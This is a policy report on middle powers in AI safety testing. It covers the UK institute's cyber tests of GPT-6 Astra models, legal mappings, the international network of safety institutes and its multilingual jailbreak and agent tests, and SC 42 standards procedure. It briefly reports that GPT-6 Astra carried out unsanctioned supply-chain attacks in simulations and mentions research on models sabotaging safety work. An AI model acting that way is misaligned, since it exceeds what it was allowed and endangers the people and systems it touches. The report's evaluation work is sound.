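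In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for a forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, based on preliminary evaluations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, confirmed the rating. In response to the rating, OpenAI encrypted the stored versions of the model, monitored all of its tool use for signs of misalignment and paused internal work that did not comply with the new safeguards.

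Outside evidence on the second condition was mixed. The security company Irregular found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities, but Irregular observed no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

On 1 December, Britain's AI Security Institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which describes a test on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network's design had been through a security review, and its builders had not planted a way to compromise it. The models had to find and exploit a way in on their own, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs.

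The institute concluded in its accompanying blog post that the result supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. It also cautioned that the network had no active defenders and that a mistake in the set-up gave the models extra starting access. The network was hardened, but the test does not show how the models would fare against an alert security team.

OpenAI had settled on its rating for GPT-6 Astra three months before the institute published its results, so the December test cannot have caused the rating. The case shows that a public laboratory can produce evidence in the terms of a company's own threshold, which would make it harder for the company to defend lowering the rating later. Showing that an institute had changed a rating would require a record of the company's provisional rating, the institute's result and a revision that followed from that result.

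The institute's findings do not always agree with the developer's. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, and the new model received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of internal coding tasks. On 28 September the institute reported that, in its own simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Both results can be true, because a model may behave better in ordinary coding and worse in a particular kind of cyber task. Without the institute's tests, the public would have had only OpenAI's more favourable result.

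A state institute may affect how a country prepares for a model even when it has no effect on the model itself. After the December test, for example, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

### What the law adds in twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules on general-purpose AI in their twenty jurisdictions to see how often a test has any consequences. They chose the sample for regional spread and for the languages the team could read, so its percentages do not describe middle powers in general. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched laws, guidance, strategies and bills for provisions in four areas: systemic risk assessment, evaluation and verification, prohibitions and the detection of breaches, and serious incident reporting.

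The dataset includes instruments that define general-purpose AI or a recognised subclass, such as generative AI, or that address risks specific to such systems. The researchers usually made one record for each relevant section and coded who bore the duty, what the section required and whether it was binding. If a completed search found nothing, they recorded an absence. An AI model helped extract most of the records, and a researcher checked each one against the original text. Outside experts reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction.

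The final dataset has 101 instruments and 382 provisions. Of these provisions, 85 (22 per cent) are in binding law, and the European Union and Brazil account for 44 of those. Ten jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, six are binding, and 90 allow or expect organisations to assess themselves. Most of these provisions name a type of test without saying what counts as a pass, so an institute could run the test perfectly and still have no agreed standard for reporting a failure.

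These counts need careful reading because a long document divided into many sections produces more records than a short one, whatever its importance, and because the team left out defence and national security. That omission matters for bodies such as Britain's, which has close ties to the intelligence services. Its interim director used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. It may have some influence that no public document describes.

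The mapping also names 144 organisations behind the rules, of which 113, or nearly four in five, predate the regulation of general-purpose AI. Ministries and sectoral regulators are the largest groups, and only two are standards bodies. Existing regulators have advantages. A financial supervisor, for example, already knows the banks and can put pressure on any that ignore its guidance. But it has no authority over firms outside its sector, and few of the firms it supervises build frontier models.

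By contrast, few of the newer bodies have enforcement powers. Of the 31 created specifically for AI, only the European AI Office and two bodies in the United Arab Emirates have them, and Kenya's proposed AI commissioner would too. If Kenya's parliament passes the bill creating the commissioner, the country will have an AI regulator with more formal power than Britain's institute, but that power would be of little use without staff who can judge a developer's evidence.

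Schwab and colleagues conclude that state bodies outside the European Union lack authority rather than capability. Their data support the claim about authority better than the claim about capability, because the researchers recorded each body's powers but not its staff, budget or technical skill. Giving every institute the power to restrict models would do little good if most could not test them properly.

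### A 24-country assessment from China

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, offers some evidence on capability. The Conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. Qiao Qian, Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the assessment. The writing group came from Chinese universities, Zeng's institute and the Conference. Contributors included people from Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, from Britain's BSI, and from SaferAI, a non-profit group.

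The 24 countries include the United States and China, so the researchers were partly assessing their own government. Thirteen of the countries also appear in Schwab and colleagues' mapping, but Kenya is not in the assessment. The researchers answered 130 detailed yes-or-no questions using public information up to 31 August 2026. They grouped the answers under 22 indicators and gave each country one of five grades on each indicator. They describe the top two grades as "relatively stable arrangements" and publish no overall scores or ranking.

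| Indicator | Countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Coordination between agencies, and dedicated regulators | More than half |
| Safety research and risk modelling | Nearly half |
| Independent verification and compliance review | More than 40% |
| Adversarial testing and system-level evaluation | Fewer than 40% |
| Incident reporting | About a quarter |
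| Control over deployment | About a fifth |

Countries are thus better at setting up committees, laws and standards than at testing models or checking what companies tell them. The grading rules explain part of the difference. A country can earn the second-highest grade for standards by adopting international AI standards, joining SC 42 as a participating member and publishing a work plan. Earning the same grade for adversarial testing takes more specialised work, because the country needs published results from tests of systems, and either published attacks on specific models or formal arrangements for assessment before deployment.

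The testing grades also reflect more than the work of state bodies. Companies' results count towards their home country's grade, which helps countries with large developers. A middle power with a competent institute might still score poorly because it has no such company. A missing document can also lower a grade, though the authors acknowledge that failing to find evidence of an arrangement does not prove that it is absent.

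Even so, the assessment suggests that authority is not the only thing missing. High-income countries did better overall, and the assessment links uneven progress in safety research and adversarial testing to the need for specialist teams, accumulated tools and sustained investment. A government cannot obtain these by passing a law. A country such as Kenya or Chile may find it easier to enact a well-drafted power to inspect models than to find the people to use it.

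### How secure are the institutes?

Several of these state bodies have changed their names in their first three years. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and in its review of 2025 it described the new name as reflecting a clearer and more focused remit. It has continued its broader work, and in 2026 it published research on chatbot flattery, whether models would sabotage safety research, and how AI affects workers' productivity, as well as many cyber evaluations. Canada's institute is now the Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science institute, a name close to the international network's new one.

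Renaming an institute can be harmless, or even useful if it helps the institute survive a change of political mood. It is more worrying when ministers can redirect the work just as easily. The British institute has no statutory mandate, so a government could shrink it or give it another job without parliament having to repeal anything. DSIT calls its spending figures a guide and reserves the right to move money away from work that does not deliver what it expected. The department has also absorbed other bodies, including the UK Space Agency, which lost its separate status in April 2026.

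The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI, which probably helps the institute's findings reach the top of government quickly and may make companies more willing to cooperate. The institute could lose this advantage under a future prime minister with less interest in AI, or if someone else became the adviser. Legislation is also vulnerable to changes of government. In Chile, experts told Schwab and colleagues that the administration that took office in March 2026 had not supported the country's AI bill, and two of them expected the bill to go no further in its present form.

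Recruitment may be a more immediate problem than politics. Frontier developers want to hire the same people who can test frontier models. The AI Security Institute offers recruits early access to several unreleased models, ample computing power and a chance to influence how governments handle AI. Its senior scientists have worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so the offer evidently appeals to some. Hiring from the companies brings in knowledge that is hard to get elsewhere, but an institute with many of their former employees has to take care to remain independent of them.

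Good researchers join a state institute partly to see unreleased models, and developers have more reason to share those models with an institute that employs good researchers. Britain secured both the researchers and the access early, but a new institute in a smaller country starts without either, and higher salaries alone may not attract its first few specialists.

Institutes also have to keep replacing their tests. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 became only the second model to complete one of the British institute's multi-step attack simulations. By December, a model had also compromised the institute's hardest test network. If a government funds a laboratory once and then freezes its budget, the laboratory's tests could stop distinguishing between strong models within a year.

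## What does a country gain from joining the network of safety institutes?

A small institute can stretch its budget by sharing the work of building and checking tests with institutes abroad. The international network of safety institutes is the main place where governments do this. Technical staff from member countries can compare results with each other, take part in joint tests and help draft common guidance. Membership does not entitle them to see unreleased models, and the network's publications do not bind governments or companies.

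### From Seoul to San Diego

The idea of a network dates from the AI summit in Seoul, where the leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* on 21 May 2024 (UK government, 2024). They declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners" and listed joint steps, all optional, such as exchanging tests and datasets, sharing information about models and monitoring safety incidents.

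The US commerce and state departments launched the network by hosting its first meeting, in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, and the US institute became its first chair, according to NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024). The network's mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) lists four areas of work: research, common practices for testing, shared ways of interpreting tests, and help for countries outside the group. Some members also promised funding, including $1.8 million a year for four years from South Korea for research on the risks of AI-generated content.

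The members met again in Vancouver in July 2025 and in San Diego in the first week of December. According to the UK government's press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (9 December 2025), the San Diego meeting confirmed the network's present name and made Britain its coordinator. The new name leaves out the word "safety", although the joint work had been largely about measurement from the start. The American centre hosted the San Diego meeting and remains a member. In February, NIST (2026) announced that the centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

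### Who got in

Shortly before the San Francisco meeting, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) observed in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that the network had no formal procedure for deciding who was eligible to join. The unusual cases are therefore the best guide to how entry works.

| Country or bloc | Signed the Seoul statement? | Had an institute in May 2024? | Member of the network? |
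|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, Singapore, United Kingdom, United States | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| European Union | Yes | Yes, a safety unit in its AI Office | Yes |
| Canada, South Korea | Yes | Planned | Yes |
| France | Yes | No, created in January 2025 | Yes |
| Australia | Yes | No, announced in late 2025 | Yes |
| Kenya | No | No, and still none in mid-2026 | Yes |
| Germany, Italy | Yes | No | Only through the European Union |
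| India | No | No, launched in 2025 | No |
| China | No | No official national institute | No |

A country could join the network without having a safety institute, as Kenya did. Kenya had not signed the Seoul statement either. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the American secretaries of commerce and state confirmed Kenya as the last of the ten founders in September 2024. The network's mission statement refers to institutes and "government mandated offices", so a member needed some responsible state body, but not a specialised laboratory.

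France and Australia created their institutes after they joined the network. Membership may have encouraged both governments to do so, but the timing does not prove it. France was about to host its own summit, which could have been reason enough, and two of its public laboratories had announced a joint programme for evaluating models in May 2024.

Having an institute also does not automatically make a country a member. India has one but has not joined, although it may not have wanted to. The network had the same ten members in July 2026 as at its launch.

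China's absence has more to do with politics. Adan and colleagues named several Chinese bodies that did work similar to a safety institute's, including the Shanghai AI Lab, and said the likely obstacle was the reluctance of the United States and its allies. The founders, especially the United States, seem to have put trust ahead of technical capacity when choosing partners. Capacity mattered more once the members began testing models together.

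### Three joint tests

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint test in October and November 2024. They chose Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, and three public benchmarks: school mathematics problems, a reading test with some unanswerable questions, and a test of ability in fourteen languages. They wanted to find out whether three laboratories would get the same result, though they knew that some of the benchmarks were too easy to reveal anything new about the model.

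When the institutes in Singapore, Britain and the United States tested the same model on mathematics problems, their results at first differed. Singapore's institute measured an accuracy of 89.9 per cent, against 94.8 per cent in Britain and 96.4 per cent in the United States. The teams compared their code and the model's answers, and traced the differences to how each program picked out the final answer and how much text it allowed the model to write. Singapore's corrected figure was 96.2 per cent, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. Working alone, Singapore's institute might have underrated the model by about six percentage points without noticing. Catching this error is the most concrete benefit of membership that the network has documented.

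Scores on the reading test ranged from 73.3 in Britain to 82.7 in the United States, where the team had let the model reason step by step and had put more effort into its instructions. Neither team had made a mistake to debug, so the members had to discuss how hard a tester should try to bring out a model's best performance.

In February 2025, Singapore led the second test, which examined whether models' safeguards work in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) also names Japan and Britain as leaders. However, the detailed account in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) strongly suggests that Singapore did most of the work. Its institute ran the tests in all ten languages, wrote the guide for the people marking the answers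 and led the analysis. The other participants were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea. The United States did not take part.

The institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two open models, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They produced more than 6,000 translated prompts. Some were requests for help with a crime or a breach of privacy, and others were attempted jailbreaks, which are tricks to make a model ignore its safeguards. A third model graded the answers, and human annotators at the institutes then checked the grades.

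On average, the annotators found 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Safeguards were generally a little weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of the jailbreak prompts acceptably. But on privacy, English did worse than the best of the other languages, by about 8 percentage points for one model and 14 for the other.

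The results for the grading model matter more for testing methods, because laboratories use such models to save the cost of human annotators. The grading model disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers and 15 per cent of the Telugu ones. It often accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave the harmful help. In one case, the prompt was about running a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man. The tested model explained what the test would need and recommended a lawyer. The grading model rated this answer acceptable, but the human annotator did not.

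Canada's institute, which ran the Cantonese tests, judged the answers by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. In that setting, some prompts meant to be malicious were not, a problem that better translation could not solve. Such tests need people who know the local law as well as the language, so small countries can contribute expertise that a large laboratory in London or Washington may lack. The scores are only indicative, since they come from two models, one run per language and few annotators.

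The third test, in July 2025, covered AI agents and was the network's largest up to then, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cybersecurity. The same nine members took part, again without the United States.

Singapore's part used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, with simulated tools so that an agent's mistakes would harm nobody. In one type of task, a user asks the agent to post messages from a file, one of which contains a password. The agent passes if it leaves the password out or asks the user what to do. Kenya wrote 10 of the 79 original fraud tasks, according to the list of datasets in Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*. France and South Korea reran parts of the test with different settings.

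Even in their best languages, the two agents passed only about 57 and 35 per cent of tasks, whereas the highest rates in the earlier tests of conversation were about 99 per cent. The models and tasks were different, so the gap is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe. The two grading models gave different results from humans on about 23 and 28 per cent of tasks, and in most languages they were too lenient.

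For the cybersecurity part, Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two open models on hacking exercises and changed one setting at a time. Doubling the limit on how much text a model could process per attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, hardly raised the number of successes. UK AISI warned that this might not hold for more capable models, and by 2026 its own researchers had found that a larger computing budget does change a model's measured ability. The members' advice to choose the limit separately for each test has therefore held up better than the result.

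### Did anyone else adopt the methods?

Singapore's role in these tests is the best evidence so far of a middle power shaping a test method. Singapore designed the procedure for the second test, and the members reused that procedure in the third with changes based on what they had learned from the second, including a second grading model and more detailed human marking. In early 2026 the members agreed that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists this as one of eight points of consensus.

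Singapore and South Korea later ran their own test of how agents leak data during routine work. According to Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks*, it grew out of a weakness they had noticed in the third joint test. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports that Singapore also announced a testing guide for agents and an accreditation scheme for testing firms in October 2026. If the guide draws on the joint tests, the scheme could bring their methods into commercial practice.

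Developers have also noticed the work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the leading developers set up, cites the Singapore-led test as evidence that safeguards can weaken outside English, in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026). (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The citation does not show that any developer changed a test or a model because of the result.

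It is harder to say what would have happened without Singapore. Someone would probably have organised a multilingual test eventually, since the American institute had already run a fourteen-language benchmark in the first test and the members had concluded from it that native speakers should help. But that test might not have included Telugu or Kiswahili, or had people in each country check the grades. There is no sign that any member opposed Singapore's approach, so the case does not show that Singapore could have prevailed in a dispute.

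The United States may have had more influence on the network's written guidance, despite missing two of the three tests. The members' first guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), builds on a NIST document on much the same subject, as AISI acknowledges. NIST had also said that the consensus reached in San Diego reflected many of the American centre's efforts. A middle power that contributes staff to joint tests can therefore shape how they run, but a larger member may still supply the starting text for the guidance.

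Singapore, Canada and France each published a paper alongside the guide in July 2026. Singapore's covered testing whole AI systems and not just the models inside them. Canada's covered what evaluators should disclose, and France's covered what to test first when money and time are short. The members plan to write guidance on agents next, so Singapore has another chance to get its methods into a common text.

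### Should some members count for more?

Adan and colleagues proposed three tiers of membership. Core members would be countries with an established institute or an equivalent body. They would vote, lead working groups and see everything the network shares, and in return would have to contribute to its running and maintain good cybersecurity. Associate members, whose work on AI safety is still at an early stage, would join working groups and see some of the material, but would not vote. Observers could include companies, universities and international organisations, which would advise on particular projects.

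Tiers of membership would let the network grow without slowing down. Ten technical teams can agree on a test more easily than fifty, and each additional recipient of sensitive material could leak it. Tiers would also allow the network to involve China without the United States having to share everything with it. The Chinese government could be an associate, or a Chinese laboratory could be an observer.

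CSIS similarly suggested that applicants should first show a minimum of expertise and capacity, and that members who invest more should have a greater say. It expected this to put the American and British institutes in the lead. CSIS argued that a government has more reason to fund an institute if doing so brings influence.

Such rules could make an early lead permanent. An institute that leads one working group gains experience and contacts, which then justify choosing it to lead the next. Adan and colleagues also wanted a small secretariat with permanent places for the countries with the most developed institutes, probably Britain and the United States, and rotating places for other core members. CSIS insisted that it did not want an "elite club", but a country that must prove its capacity before joining cannot use membership to build that capacity.

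The joint tests support this objection. In 2024 neither Australia nor Kenya had an institute, and CSIS suggested that both should contribute in more specialised ways while the mature institutes took on more responsibility. Eight months later Australia was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests. It drew on its national science agency, a university institute and two other organisations, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025). Kenya supplied fraud tasks and helped analyse the cybersecurity results. A strict rule that voting members must have an institute might have denied both countries a vote while the network relied on their work.

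A fairer rule would be based on what a country can contribute to a given project, and would set a date for reviewing each member's tier. Funding would also help, because a small member may be able to do the technical work but not travel to every meeting. Kenya is not on the Australian department's list of those represented at the Vancouver meeting, where the network presented the third test. Adan and colleagues suggested a joint fund that could pay for members with few resources to take part.

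### What members tell one another

Membership does not entitle a country to any particular information. In the mission statement, members promise to share results "as appropriate", so the institute that holds the results decides whether to share them. In practice this gives Britain and the United States an advantage, because their institutes have the closest relations with the companies that build frontier models.

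Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposed that the two institutes first ask whether the information could be a company's property and whether a leak could help somebody build or misuse a powerful model. If neither is the case, they should share it by default. This covers testing standards, evaluation software, definitions of an AI incident and advice on how to run an institute. The institutes should decide case by case whether to share early research findings, forecasts of what models will be able to do and test results for models already on the market. They should not give the whole network pre-release test results, access to unreleased models or model weights, although they might share some of this with one trusted ally.

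The argument for these limits is that companies mostly give the institutes access voluntarily, so a single leak could lead them to withdraw it, and then nobody in government would see the model early. Adan and colleagues also advised against access to unreleased models through the network. They added that companies cooperate with London and Washington partly because those governments can put pressure on them, which the network cannot do.

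These are good reasons for caution, but that caution leaves most middle powers dependent on two larger members. Middle powers' staff can help improve a test but learn the results only after the model's release. Because they have less experience with the newest models, they have less to offer and are easier to keep excluding. Thurnherr accepts that the limits should change if governments gain the power to compel disclosure. In the meantime, the two institutes could promptly tell other members, without technical detail, that a coming model has crossed a threshold that matters for national defences. Even that warning would need the developer's consent or an agreement that allowed it.

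In early 2026, the network's members listed the question of what to share as open. Canada's paper that July argued for as much transparency as possible about an evaluation's purpose and method, while withholding dangerous material such as datasets on biological weapons or details of successful jailbreaks.

Governments can also share information outside the network. Britain's agreement with Norway, which is not a member, provides for exchanging testing methods. Japan's and South Korea's institutes held their first joint technical workshop in October 2026, with about 30 participants (春夏冬, 2026, *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介*). Both are members, but two institutes can arrange a workshop without a network.

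The Seoul statement had listed monitoring incidents as a possible joint task, but Singapore sought help with incident reporting outside the network. On 28 October 2026, its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot scheme at an online meeting of leaders hosted by Norway and Finland, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). Technical staff can agree on what counts as an incident, but a promise to report one may have to come from a minister or a head of government.

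### One seat for many countries

A country without an institute can also take part in the network by pooling resources with others. The main example is the EU AI Office, which represents Germany, Italy and most other EU members. Pooling saves money and scarce staff. In 2024 CSIS expected the Office's safety unit to have about 50 people, when the more established national institutes had 20 to 30. The Office was also one of the three bodies that ran the network's cybersecurity tests, which few small European countries could have done alone.

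A seat shared through the European AI Office is less useful to a government that wants its own priorities on the agenda, because the Office belongs to the European Commission, which does not take instructions from national governments. France also has its own seat, and French was included in both multilingual tests. Germany and Italy have only the shared seat, and neither test included German or Italian. Members chose the languages partly by what their own staff could speak and partly to mix widely used languages with ones that have less training data. The omission may therefore have had nothing to do with seats, though a German institute in the network could at least have offered to test German.

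Adan and colleagues mention regional institutes as a way for many more countries to take part without each paying for its own. Europe had an advantage because the Commission already had staff, a budget and an AI law to enforce. Governments in Africa or Latin America would first need to agree on who pays for a regional institute, who appoints its director and which country's companies it may examine. Kenya has a seat in the network, but it represents only itself, not the rest of Africa. Neighbouring countries could start more cheaply by lending staff to a joint test, much as Australia drew on several organisations before it had an institute.

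## Who writes the international AI standards?

The members of the network can publish guidance on testing as soon as they agree on it. For the same method to become an ISO/IEC standard, it has to go through SC 42, where only national standards bodies vote. Officially, the experts who write the text represent only themselves. A country that wants to shape a standard therefore needs both experts who can draft it and a national body with clear goals for it.

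### From proposal to publication

The ISO/IEC Directives set out the procedure. The current edition (ISO/IEC, 2026), which took effect on 5 October 2026, is the first to put both organisations under a single set of rules. It replaced a separate supplement for JTC 1, SC 42's parent committee. ISO (2026) had told its members about the change in May. The standards that SC 42 has already published were developed under earlier versions of the rules.

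Suppose Singapore's safety institute wants to turn the network's multilingual tests into a standard. The institute cannot submit the proposal itself. Proposals can come from a national standards body, the committee's secretariat, another committee, the management of ISO or IEC, or an international organisation with a category A liaison, the closest form of partnership. The institute would probably go to Singapore's national body, which would have to name a project leader and supply a first draft or at least an outline.

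SC 42's participating members, which must vote and contribute, then have 12 weeks to vote, or eight if the chair shortens the ballot. The proposal needs the support of two-thirds of those voting, not counting abstentions and votes against that lack a justification. In a committee with 17 or more participating members, at least five of those in favour must also name experts to work on the project. If too few do, the proposal fails even with two-thirds support, although the proposer can ask for another four weeks to find the missing experts.

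A working group writes the draft. Participating members appoint its experts individually, and some partner organisations may do so too. Under the Directives, an expert appointed by a national body acts in a personal capacity, not as its official representative. In the working group, a British expert can therefore support a clause that BSI, the British standards body, later votes against. The separation is less strict in practice because the national body picks the expert and the Directives recommend that the two keep in close contact.

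The working group decides by consensus. Its draft then goes to the participating members and to the observing members, which may follow the work and comment. The comment period is normally eight weeks. National bodies have their main opportunity to change the content during this period, and the committee must respond to every comment. The chair judges when the participating members have reached consensus. Objectors have a right to a hearing but no veto, since the committee's leaders may decide that an objection lacks enough support, record it and proceed.

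Next comes the enquiry vote, which lasts 12 weeks and is open to every national body, including those that take no part in SC 42. The draft passes if it meets two conditions:

- at least two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members are in favour
- no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against

The count again excludes abstentions and votes against that lack technical comments. If the draft passes and needs no technical changes, it goes straight to publication. Otherwise the national bodies vote again, over six weeks and under the same two conditions, on a final text whose technical content nobody may change.

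In a hypothetical enquiry vote in a committee with 37 participating members, 25 vote in favour, eight vote against and four abstain. Ten other national bodies also vote, seven in favour and three against.

| | All 11 opponents give technical reasons | One participating member gives none |
|---|---|---|
| Participating members in favour | 25 of 33 (75.8%) | 25 of 32 (78.1%) |
| All votes against | 11 of 43 (25.6%) | 10 of 42 (23.8%) |
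| Result | The draft fails | The draft passes |

The countries hold the same opinions in both columns, but the result changes because one of them did not put its objection into technical terms. A national body supported by a laboratory or a good university department should usually be able to write a technical objection within 12 weeks, but a small office that has only just read the draft may not.

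The voting rules also favour coalitions. The United States and China together have two of the 43 votes in this example. Eleven middle powers with well-argued objections could stop a draft that both countries supported. Passing their own text would be much harder, because they would need two-thirds of the participating members.

### Who belongs to SC 42

In December 2020, SC 42 had 31 participating and 16 observing members, according to ISO. By October 2023, it had 37 participating and 23 observing members. *SC 42 Summary of Plenary Outcomes* (Diab, 2023) reported that about a third of these 60 countries were developing countries, and that some 250 delegates and experts took part in that month's meeting, two-thirds of them in person.

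Membership grew by 13 countries in just under three years, but seven of the additional members were observers. An observing member can comment on drafts and vote in the enquiry, but it has no say in which projects the committee takes on and cannot supply one of the five sets of experts that a new project needs.

Participating membership is a better sign of commitment, because members can lose it. If a participating member both misses two meetings in a row and has no experts working on standards, or if it fails to vote in a ballot, it gets a reminder and may drop to observer status. It can return after a year. But a country that sends one expert counts the same as one that sends twenty.

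The number of partner organisations has grown faster. SC 42 had eight of these partners, known as category A liaisons, in 2020 and 26 by June 2026, according to ISO. They include the OECD, UNESCO, the World Trade Organization and MLCommons, an association that produces AI benchmarks. Liaisons can propose projects, comment on drafts and appoint experts, but cannot vote. The European Commission is also a liaison, which gives the European Union a role in drafting. Neither the network of safety institutes nor the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, is a liaison.

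### The chair, the convenors and the editors

American influence in SC 42 is greatest in the committee's leadership. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit that represents the United States in ISO, runs the secretariat. Wael William Diab, who is also American, has chaired the committee since its creation in 2017.

Below that level, other countries hold most of the posts. Each working group has a convenor, who runs its meetings and reports to the committee. The table shows the convenors of nine groups in November 2024, as listed by ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024). The committee runs some groups jointly with another committee, which may supply a second convenor.

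| Group's subject | Convenor's country |
|---|---|
| Foundational standards | Canada |
| Data | United States |
| Trustworthiness | Ireland |
| Use cases and applications | Japan |
| Computational approaches | China |
| Quality and testing (joint) | United Kingdom, for both committees |
| Health informatics (joint) | Japan |
| Functional safety (joint) | Italy |
| Natural language processing (joint) | France and South Africa |

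Switzerland and Australia supplied two more convenors. Of the 13 convenorships, the United States and China held one each and other countries held 11.

Several of these countries, including Ireland, Italy, Switzerland and South Africa, have no seat of their own in the network of safety institutes. Singapore led the network's multilingual tests but had no convenorship in SC 42. Running a good testing laboratory and leading a standards group evidently take different skills.

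People in these posts are responsible for the process but have no right to decide the content. The chair has no vote, and chairs, convenors and secretariats must all set aside their national positions. But the chair judges whether a draft has consensus, and the secretariat prepares the agenda and proposes what to do after each round of comments. A person in one of these posts hears about problems early and can influence how long the committee spends on them.

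The chair's post may soon be open. Diab's term ends in 2027, and the new Directives limit a chair to nine years in total. ISO and IEC ask the secretariat for its plans a year before a term ends, so they should be contacting ANSI around now. The rules now encourage secretariats to consider candidates from other countries and allow committees to appoint vice-chairs. ANSI will still make the nomination, which needs a two-thirds majority in JTC 1, but Canada, Japan or Britain could reasonably suggest a candidate.

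Project editors revise the drafts on the working group's instructions, and SC 42's records list their countries for the early years. In October 2020 the committee reappointed editors for 11 projects. Four had British editors, two had German editors, two had a French editor, and India, Japan and China had one project each. None had an American editor, although Americans had edited two of the 13 projects on the previous year's list.

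India provides the best-documented case of a middle power getting its own idea through SC 42. In 2018 it proposed a standard on managing the process of analysing very large datasets. The committee agreed to hold a ballot in April 2019 and had approved the project by October, with Gautam Banerjee of India as editor. The standard came out in 2022 as ISO/IEC 24668. Together, these facts are fairly good evidence of India's influence, but the records do not show whether anybody opposed the idea. The standard also has little to do with the dangers of frontier models.

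India managed this with very few leadership posts across ISO. Germany, which has hundreds, seems to have done something similar in SC 42. It submitted a proposal on risk assessment in 2018, and a German later edited the committee's standard on AI risk management.

### Two decades of leadership in ISO and IEC

SC 42 is one of hundreds of committees. *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024), from the United States Studies Centre at the University of Sydney, covers all of them, using annual reports and archived web pages from more than two decades. It counts secretariats and convenorships as leadership posts.

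China's rise is the most obvious change. It held 21 such posts in ISO in 1998 and 373 in 2023, and the number of ISO committees it participated in grew from 465 to 763 over roughly the last two decades. Its IEC secretariats rose from six in 2012 to 15 in 2024, but it still ranked sixth, far behind Germany with 38 and the United States with 27.

ISO's tables allow a comparison with the main middle powers. The totals below combine secretariats and convenorships. The 2018 figures come from ISO and the 2023 figures from ISO (2024).

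| Country | Total, 2018 | Secretariats, 2023 | Convenorships, 2023 | Total, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 529 | 93 | 416 | 509 |
| Germany | 523 | 133 | 367 | 500 |
| China | 237 | 81 | 292 | 373 |
| Japan | 286 | 81 | 228 | 309 |
| United Kingdom | 324 | 75 | 229 | 304 |
| France | 274 | 82 | 220 | 302 |
| South Korea | 131 | 22 | 117 | 139 |
| India | 23 | 11 | 18 | 29 |

Germany has almost as many posts as the United States. Germany, Japan, Britain and France together had 1,415 in 2023, compared with 882 for the United States and China. China's gains have coincided with American and British losses. According to ISO, the United States had 653 posts in 2012 and Britain had 414. By 2023, the American total had fallen by 22 per cent and the British total by 27 per cent.

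Countries can build this kind of position within a generation. South Korea went from no ISO secretariats in 2000 to 20 in 2021, and Japan went from 35 to 81, according to *Participation in ISO* by SESEC, a European project that follows standards work in China. Over the decade to 2023, only China increased its ISO leadership more than South Korea did, though China's increase was over five times as large.

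Scientific strength alone does not make a country a leader in standards bodies. The United States Studies Centre found that countries with more patents or more scientific and engineering articles generally held more leadership posts, but European countries held more than their output would predict and China held fewer. India published about 207,000 articles in 2022, the third most of any country. Yet it ranked 15th for ISO leadership in 2024 and had no IEC secretariats, even though its government had been aiming for more posts since 2018.

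India's position fits Büthe and Mattli's argument that domestic organisation matters, but other explanations are possible. Germany and France had decades to accumulate posts before India's research grew, and a country that runs a committee well has little reason to give it up. Money also matters, because a national body must show it can fund a secretariat before it gets one.

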